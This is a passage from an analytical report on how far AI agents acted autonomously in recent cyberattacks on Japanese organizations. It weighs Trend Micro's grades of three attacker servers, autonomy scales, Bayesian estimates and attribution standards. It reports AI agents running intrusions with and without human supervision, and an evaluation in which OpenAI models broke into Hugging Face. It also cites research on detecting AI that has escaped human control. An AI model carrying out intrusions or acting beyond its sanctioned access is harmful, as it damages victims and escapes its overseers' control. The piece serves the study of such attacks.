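The Palisade decoy would also have missed much of the Japanese campaign, because the attackers that Cyber Security Cloud and GMO followed targeted companies' websites, and some adapted to a particular site's features. To attract them, a honeypot would have to look like a real Japanese shop or loyalty scheme, with accounts and points. It could then record how an attacker responds to an unusual error, evidence missing from the published account of the 326 addresses.

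### Why incident totals don't measure AI

TrendAI counted 607 incidents in Japan in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 594 for all of 2025. The monthly average rose 36%, from 49.5 to about 67. The National Cybersecurity Office, part of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, also saw a large rise in data leaks from cyberattacks, including leaks of a million records or more. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026) reported that the office treated AI's involvement only as a possibility.

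TrendAI counts an incident when an organization announces it, whatever tools the attacker used. The total can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies may disclose more when leaks are in the news, and a break-in at one supplier can lead dozens of its customers to announce incidents. An announcement can also come months after the attack.

A newly discovered flaw in popular software could have the same effect. JPCERT/CC, in its warning of 8 October, listed exploitation of a flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program, among the methods behind the recent leaks. Attackers could have exploited it with ordinary scripts, with agents or by hand, and the victims would have added the same number of incidents to the total in each case.

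The increase alone also doesn't show what share of the incidents involved AI. At the 2025 rate, nine months would have brought about 446 incidents, and 2026 had about 161 more. AI might have caused none of the additional incidents. It might also have played a part in hundreds of the other 446, if attackers who used to work by hand switched to AI agents and broke into the same number of organizations as before. To measure AI's share, investigators would have to examine and classify a representative sample of the incidents, including those where they found no sign of AI.

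Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University who advises the city of Kobe on cyberattacks, argued in November that AI was not the only cause of the leaks. He told INTERNET Watch, in *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026), that AI was a threat but hardly a major one for organizations that dealt properly with their weaknesses. That is plausible for attacks through known flaws, but less reassuring for an organization that needs weeks to install an update, because an attacker with AI agents may be able to test far more sites in that time.

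## Why the same traces fit different degrees of autonomy

Even a complete record of an intrusion would not settle how much of it AI did, because "how much" has at least four meanings: the share of commands the AI issued, the share of consequential decisions it made, the number of stages it ran unattended, or what the attacker could not have done without it.

### Four measures of one intrusion

In a hypothetical intrusion of 100 commands, the AI issues 90 and a human types ten. The human makes three of the five decisions that matter to the outcome: which company to attack, whether to go from testing a weakness to using it, and which data to copy. The AI makes the other two: which stolen account to log in with and when to leave. The AI's share of the attack is 90% measured by commands and 40% measured by decisions.

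Suppose the attack also had six stages, and the human stepped in during every stage except reconnaissance. By the third measure, the AI's share is one stage in six, or 17%. The fourth measure doesn't produce a percentage. If the human was a professional who could have done the same work in a week, the AI saved time but made nothing new possible. If the human had never broken into anything before, the whole intrusion may have depended on the AI.

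The result of counting commands depends on how someone wrote them, even though counting looks like the most objective method. Suppose 80 of the AI's 90 commands checked 80 machines one at a time. A single command with a list of the machines could have done the same job. The AI would then have issued 11 of 21 commands, or 52%, although its part in the attack was the same.

The share of decisions is closer to what most people mean by autonomy, but analysts have to agree on which decisions were consequential and how to count those that the AI proposed and the human approved. If the AI had proposed all five and the human had simply agreed to three of them, one analyst could put the AI's share at 40% and another at 100%.

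The fourth measure requires comparing the attack with how it would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. The attacker's skill is a partial guide to that. Cisco Talos found that prior skill had a large effect on what attackers could accomplish with AI. Novices got limited tools and had limited success, while advanced users got sophisticated tools. So the attackers who produce the most with AI may also be the ones who would have done best without it. The experienced operator in Case C could probably have written the scripts unaided, though perhaps not as many. A better test would be to give people of similar skill the same practice target, let half of them use a model, and compare how far they got.

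### Percentages with different units

These differences make it impossible to rank the percentages that security firms and AI companies have published. For example, the 89% from Patriot Bait is a share of text, so it isn't comparable to the 80 to 90% from GTG-1002, which is a provider's estimate of tactical work, even though the figures are close.

The unit can also change when others repeat a figure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic's estimate as 80 to 90% of "the effort", with humans involved only at critical decision points. *AI Malware*, an analysis by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, said critics had objected that the campaign still needed "10% human intervention at some decision points". A reader could take that phrase to mean that humans made a tenth of the decisions, although Anthropic's account suggests that they made most of the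 important ones.

To compare two attacks, an analyst would have to apply the same counting rule to both sets of logs. A simple rule would be to count the actions an agent took between one human message and the next. This would miss decisions that people made elsewhere, but a second analyst could repeat the count.

### Supervised and unattended operation

Human approval is hard to detect because it happens between the model's proposal and the tool's action. If a person reads a proposed command for ten seconds and clicks "yes", the victim's server receives the same request ten seconds later than it would have without the approval. A slow model could cause the same delay. At ten seconds each, a person would need only 15 minutes to approve 90 commands.

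Supervision also comes in degrees. A person may approve every command, approve only the move to a new stage, or watch and interrupt when something looks wrong. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which concerns defenders' AI, places some of these arrangements at separate levels. At Level 2, the system waits for an analyst's approval before critical actions. At Level 3, it carries out defined tasks by itself and involves an analyst only in exceptional situations. An attacker's platform could work either way, or switch between the two within hours.

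An operator who clicks "yes" 90 times without reading appears to be supervising the agent but isn't. If the operator turns approvals off but keeps watching, and nothing goes wrong, the supervision leaves no trace, so the run looks the same as one where the operator was asleep.

An agent's mistakes are therefore the most informative part of a record about its autonomy. In the Mexican case, the attackers interrupted and corrected their agent when it went off course, which showed that they were watching. An agent that repeats a useless test for three hours is probably unsupervised. Finished reports, like those in Case A, usually leave out such mistakes and present only the results.

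The number of agents doesn't indicate how autonomous they were either. *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by the research unit of the security company Acronis, describes a single operator who used a platform of 12 agents against organizations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. The operator could have supervised the agents closely or loosely, or left them unsupervised for most of the day.

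In at least one known case, nobody ordered the attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Neither company had all the evidence, because Hugging Face had seen the agent's outward behaviour and OpenAI had the records of the run. In the Japanese cases, Trend Micro's researchers had evidence from the attackers' servers. To check their conclusions fully, they would also need the victims' evidence and the model provider's records.

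#### Thoroughness as a sign of autonomy

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, includes interviews with three experts, who all considered patterns in an attack's output the most reliable way to tell autonomous AI from human-directed misuse. One sign was excessive thoroughness. One interviewee said that a human attacker does the minimum needed, so an autonomous AI might disguise an entire program where a person would disguise one function. Another sign was great skill used for a trivial goal.

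Nineteen reports, each with an index of evidence, seem too thorough for a criminal but would be normal for a penetration tester, so the thoroughness may come from CyberStrikeAI's design. An agent would be just as thorough if a person approved its steps. The interviewees were comparing a rogue AI with a human who misuses AI, and the second category covers nearly everything criminals are known to have done with AI. Their view is also expert opinion, untested on attacks of known origin.

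### How far uniform reports can narrow the possibilities

Applying Bayes' rule to invented numbers can show how far the reports in Case A help us tell the explanations apart. The rule combines how likely each explanation seemed beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence.

Suppose a server like the one in Case A has three possible explanations: agents ran unattended, agents ran while a human approved their steps, or a person did the work manually. Before looking at the reports, an analyst considers the three equally likely. The analyst then estimates how probable uniform reports would be under each. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Trend Micro.

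| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of uniform reports | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ran unattended | 0.333 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| A human approved steps | 0.333 | 0.85 | 0.283 | 0.47 |
| The work was manual | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.600, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The reports nearly exclude manual work because they are 18 times as probable with unattended agents as with manual work. They barely separate the two kinds of agent operation because their probabilities under each, 0.90 and 0.85, are almost the same.

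The low probability for manual work depends on what "manual" means. A value of 0.05 is reasonable for a person who types commands and keeps notes, but it is too low for a person who uses an ordinary vulnerability scanner, because the scanner's reports would also be uniform. If the value were 0.40, the final probabilities would be 0.42, 0.40 and 0.19, and human-led work would remain a serious possibility. The agent platform on the server is a reason to prefer the lower value.

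The 19 reports probably have the same format because the same software produced them, so after the first few, each additional report adds almost no evidence. An analyst who counted each report separately, compounding the small advantage of unattended operation 19 times, would wrongly conclude that it was about three times as probable as supervised operation.

#### The choice of starting probabilities

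An analyst can't tell supervised agents from unattended ones using these reports, so the answer depends mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. If the analyst had begun with probabilities of 0.10 for unattended agents, 0.60 for supervised agents and 0.30 for manual work, the final probabilities would have been 0.15, 0.83 and 0.02. Two careful people could therefore accept the same estimates of how well each explanation fits the reports and still disagree about whether a human was supervising.

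The literature supports different starting assumptions about how autonomous an attack was. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive AI systems, or 83%, at its Level 3 of autonomy, and found that the offensive systems mostly worked without human approval. These findings may overstate how often real attacks run unattended, because the survey covered systems described in research, whose developers often want to show what an agent can do alone. A criminal who wants to avoid detection or steal particular data has more reason to stay involved. People stayed involved in the attacks with the best logs, including GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach.

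In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. It added that agents lost track of their work and failed to recover from simple errors. The Hugging Face intrusion followed within months. An analyst who graded Case A in October using assumptions from February would have underestimated the chance that the attack ran unattended.

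Better evidence would reduce the influence of these assumptions. One example would be a server record of eight hours of varied, adaptive tool use overnight with no human message or approval. If that record had a probability of 0.60 with unattended agents and 0.05 under either of the other explanations, adding it to the first calculation would put the probability of unattended operation at 0.92. The stored conversations on a CyberStrikeAI server could contain such a record, so the ambiguity in Case A may be only in what Trend Micro published.

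### Which attackers researchers get to see

TrendAI could study only servers that their operators had left exposed. Those servers may not be typical of the roughly 1,000 suspected servers that The Straits Times reported, and the 1,000 may not be typical of those used by attackers in general.

The direction of the bias is unclear. Careless operators may rely more on AI, as bandcampro did, because they lack the skill to work without it. An agent platform with a web page is also easier to find than a folder of scripts. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, half use agent platforms and half work by hand. If 20% of the platform users and 4% of the others leave their servers exposed, researchers will find ten platform users and two attackers who work by hand. They might conclude that five in six attackers use agent platforms, when the true share is half.

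The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A skilled group that has built its own unattended system may protect it well, and researchers would then see mostly amateurs who chat with a model and have to correct it. Finding more exposed servers would not remove either bias, because the careful attackers would still be missing from the sample.

A firm selects cases a second time when it decides what to publish. Trend Micro's three servers each fit a different grade. If the researchers chose them from a larger collection to illustrate the range, readers can't infer from the even spread how common each grade is.

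Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) shows how much a count of AI malware can depend on where the samples were collected. Unit 42 gathered 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including programs that only borrowed an AI brand's name. Only 12 of them (3%) had been found on computers protected by the company's main security product. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions. Counting the whole collection would have greatly overestimated how much AI malware customers were facing. The 12 are also an incomplete count, because they exclude attacks on other computers and attacks in which the AI ran only on the attacker's server.

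Deception adds a further uncertainty, because attackers can plant or remove traces of AI just as they can any other traces.

### Vendors as judges of the evidence

Readers have good reason to be suspicious when a security company reports an AI attack. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements of AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025, and wrote that many of the claims had turned out to be academic, experimental or underwhelming. One of the four, an apparent AI ransomware program called PromptLock, came from an academic project.

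Such claims can affect budgets before anyone checks them. Expel's *AI malware* describes a paper on AI attacks that executives used to justify security spending. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins found that none of the paper's claims were factual. It even linked AI to WannaCry, a 2017 attack that happened more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. The publisher eventually withdrew the paper.

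A security company can profit by alarming customers, but also by presenting itself as more sensible than the alarmists. Expel sells security monitoring, and Recorded Future ended its criticism of the hype by inviting readers to see how its own product tracks AI malware.

Trend Micro has made both strong and cautious statements about AI. Its press material calls TrendAI "the global AI security leader", and SMBtech quoted McArdle as saying that AI had become "a teammate embedded in the operation itself". But TrendAI also says on its research page that there is still no confirmed case of AI creating a new kind of cybercrime, only of criminals doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The October analysis is closer to this second view, since two of its three grades are below AI-driven and it emphasizes ordinary weaknesses.

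The main argument for listening to vendors is that they hold the data. Without TrendAI, the public would know nothing about these three servers, and no university or government office has published its own analysis of them. TrendAI's researchers also have experience that outsiders lack, including reading a month of one attacker's session logs. Ignoring interested parties would mean discarding most of what anyone knows about AI in real attacks.

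Some ways of ranking sources consider how close a source is to the evidence but not whether it is independent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of security incidents involving AI agents, sorts evidence into three levels. Level A includes technical reports and first-hand evidence from the parties to an incident, Level B covers reputable journalism that attributes its claims, and Level C covers unverified inference. By this standard, Trend Micro's analysis is Level A and the account in The Hacker News is Level B. That is sensible for deciding what TrendAI found, because a journalist can introduce errors. But a company's own report gets the top level even if the company gains from its conclusion.

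The incentive probably affects some parts of a report more than others. Falsely claiming that 19 reports existed would be risky, since a colleague, a victim or the police might have a copy of the server. Choosing "AI-driven" over "platform-driven" is much less risky, because both are defensible. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the description of the files than the label, and more reason to trust the label when the firm has explained how it chose it.

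### Whether another analyst would reach the same grades

Trend Micro's grades for Cases A and B make it difficult for analysts with the same evidence to reach the same grade consistently, because an agent platform can run the workflow of an attack that a human leads. GTG-1002 was such an attack, so one analyst could call it AI-driven and another AI-assisted, and neither would be wrong.

The three Japanese cases may have been easier to grade because they differed more in how much AI was used. Two analysts would probably agree on which server showed the most AI use and which showed the least, but they might well disagree about a hypothetical fourth server with both an agent platform and a long history of typed commands.

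#### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several more detailed scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Its scale runs from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, at which AI handles all security tasks in all conditions without a human. According to *CAI Fluency* (2025), which uses the same levels, a Level 3 system can carry out complete attack sequences in well-defined situations. A Level 4 system handles the whole process with minimal intervention but still needs human oversight.

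These levels describe what a product can do, not what happened in an attack. CyberStrikeAI would have the same level whether its user approved every step or left it to run unattended. Even an unattended attack would not put it at Level 5, because it would still not meet the requirement of "all conditions".

The top two levels of Recorded Future's five-level scale differ in human involvement. At Level 4, attackers use AI-native frameworks that plan and use tools with a human in the loop. At Level 5, the frameworks run campaigns from start to finish with no human oversight. Recorded Future put GTG-1002 at Level 4 and knew of no verified case at Level 5.

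But the scale is hard to apply because the company's examples don't always match its definitions. It placed Villager, which it described as an "AI-native penetration testing framework", at Level 3, although its definition puts AI-native frameworks at Level 4. It also placed HexStrike-AI, which uses several agents to run conventional tools, at Level 3. CyberStrikeAI is similar software. An analyst would put a supervised Case A at Level 3 based on the examples, but at Level 4 based on the definition.

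The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, fits the problem best. The essay treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from an agent's capability. Its five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The last two correspond roughly to supervised and unattended operation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, similarly found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, when they should measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

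The table applies the definitions to the Japanese cases, with Case A under two assumptions.

| Scale | Case A, supervised | Case A, unattended | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | AI-driven | AI-driven | AI-assisted | Limited AI assistance |
| *Cybersecurity AI* | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 or 4 | Level 2 | No clear level |
| Recorded Future | Level 3 or 4 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
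| Knight First Amendment Institute | Approver | Observer | Operator or collaborator | No clear level |

The two scales that separate supervised from unattended operation are the most useful in theory, but the published account of Case A lacks the evidence needed to apply them. Trend Micro's grade covers both possibilities, so it is less precise and therefore easier to defend. Case C is hard to place on most of these scales because they describe what an AI does during an attack, and in Case C the AI may have finished its work before the attack began.

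*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes autonomy along five dimensions instead of with a single number: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has, and whether it can create other agents. Case A would rank high for its range of actions and its open environment, since the platform covered every stage and worked on live systems. How long its agents worked at a stretch and how much authority they had are unknown. This profile is harder to fit in a headline than "AI-driven", but it would show readers which dimensions lack evidence.

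#### Attribution standards

Security firms already have standards for judging who carried out an attack. In TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts sort evidence by whether it concerns the adversary, their capabilities, their infrastructure or their victims. They grade each kind of evidence from A to F for the reliability of its source and from 1 to 6 for how credibly it connects to the attacker, with A and 1 the best. A single internet address gets D4 because many people may use it, while a custom program for loading malware gets A2.

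TrendAI keeps these scores fixed so that different analysts reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Unit 42 also starts with default scores but lets its researchers adjust them, so they can take account of unusual circumstances, such as an address that only one attacker could have used.

Neither approach would make the three AI grades repeatable as it stands, because the scores measure a connection to an attacker. The reports in Case A might score very well because they come from the attacker's own server, but they still wouldn't show whether a model chose the tests. TrendAI's published example scores also don't cover agent platforms, saved conversations with a model or code that looks AI-written. The firm could add these, giving a high score to conversations that match executed commands and a low one to tidy code comments. It would then also need a rule for turning a set of scores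 into a grade.

The framework's most useful requirement is that analysts build the strongest alternative to their own theory and raise their confidence only if the evidence can rule it out. If TrendAI applied this to Case A, the alternative to unattended agents would be agents whose steps a human approved. The published reports can't rule that out, so a claim of unattended operation would fail the test. The label "AI-driven" would pass if the unpublished evidence showed that a person had not done most of the work through the platform's manual screens. The Hacker News did not report whether Chen and Matsukawa used this procedure to assign their grades.

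AI may also make the standards less useful for their original purpose. The framework gives custom tools a high score because they take effort to develop, but a model can now write one in minutes. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who rely on AI agents may converge on the same techniques, which would make groups harder to tell apart. Malware already shows signs of this. The American think tank CSIS noted in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws specific to AI-generated templates. An analyst might once have taken such flaws as evidence that the same person wrote both programs.

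Experience with attribution also shows that published standards don't guarantee agreement. JPCERT/CC's *Tempted to Classifying APT Actors* (2025) complained that security vendors use different names for the same groups and malware. In one case, a report used another report's campaign name as the name of an attack group. "AI-driven" could easily be used just as inconsistently, and the Straits Times headline may be an early example.

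The other common systems for describing attacks are not much help with autonomy. MITRE ATT&CK is a widely used catalogue of numbered attack techniques. Anthropic matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports to the catalogue's categories, but found no numbers for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes course without a human. A supervised attack and an unattended one could therefore have identical entries. Official incident reports have a similar gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that reporting frameworks differ in the technical information they collect, and that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, emphasizes a system's autonomy more than others do.

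Trend Micro could test its grades without waiting for a common standard. It could give two teams copies of the same servers, with victims' names removed, and have them independently grade each stage for who chose the action, who approved it and which artefact supports the answer. If the teams agreed on Cases A, B and C but disagreed on mixed cases such as the Mexican breach, the firm would know which definitions to fix.
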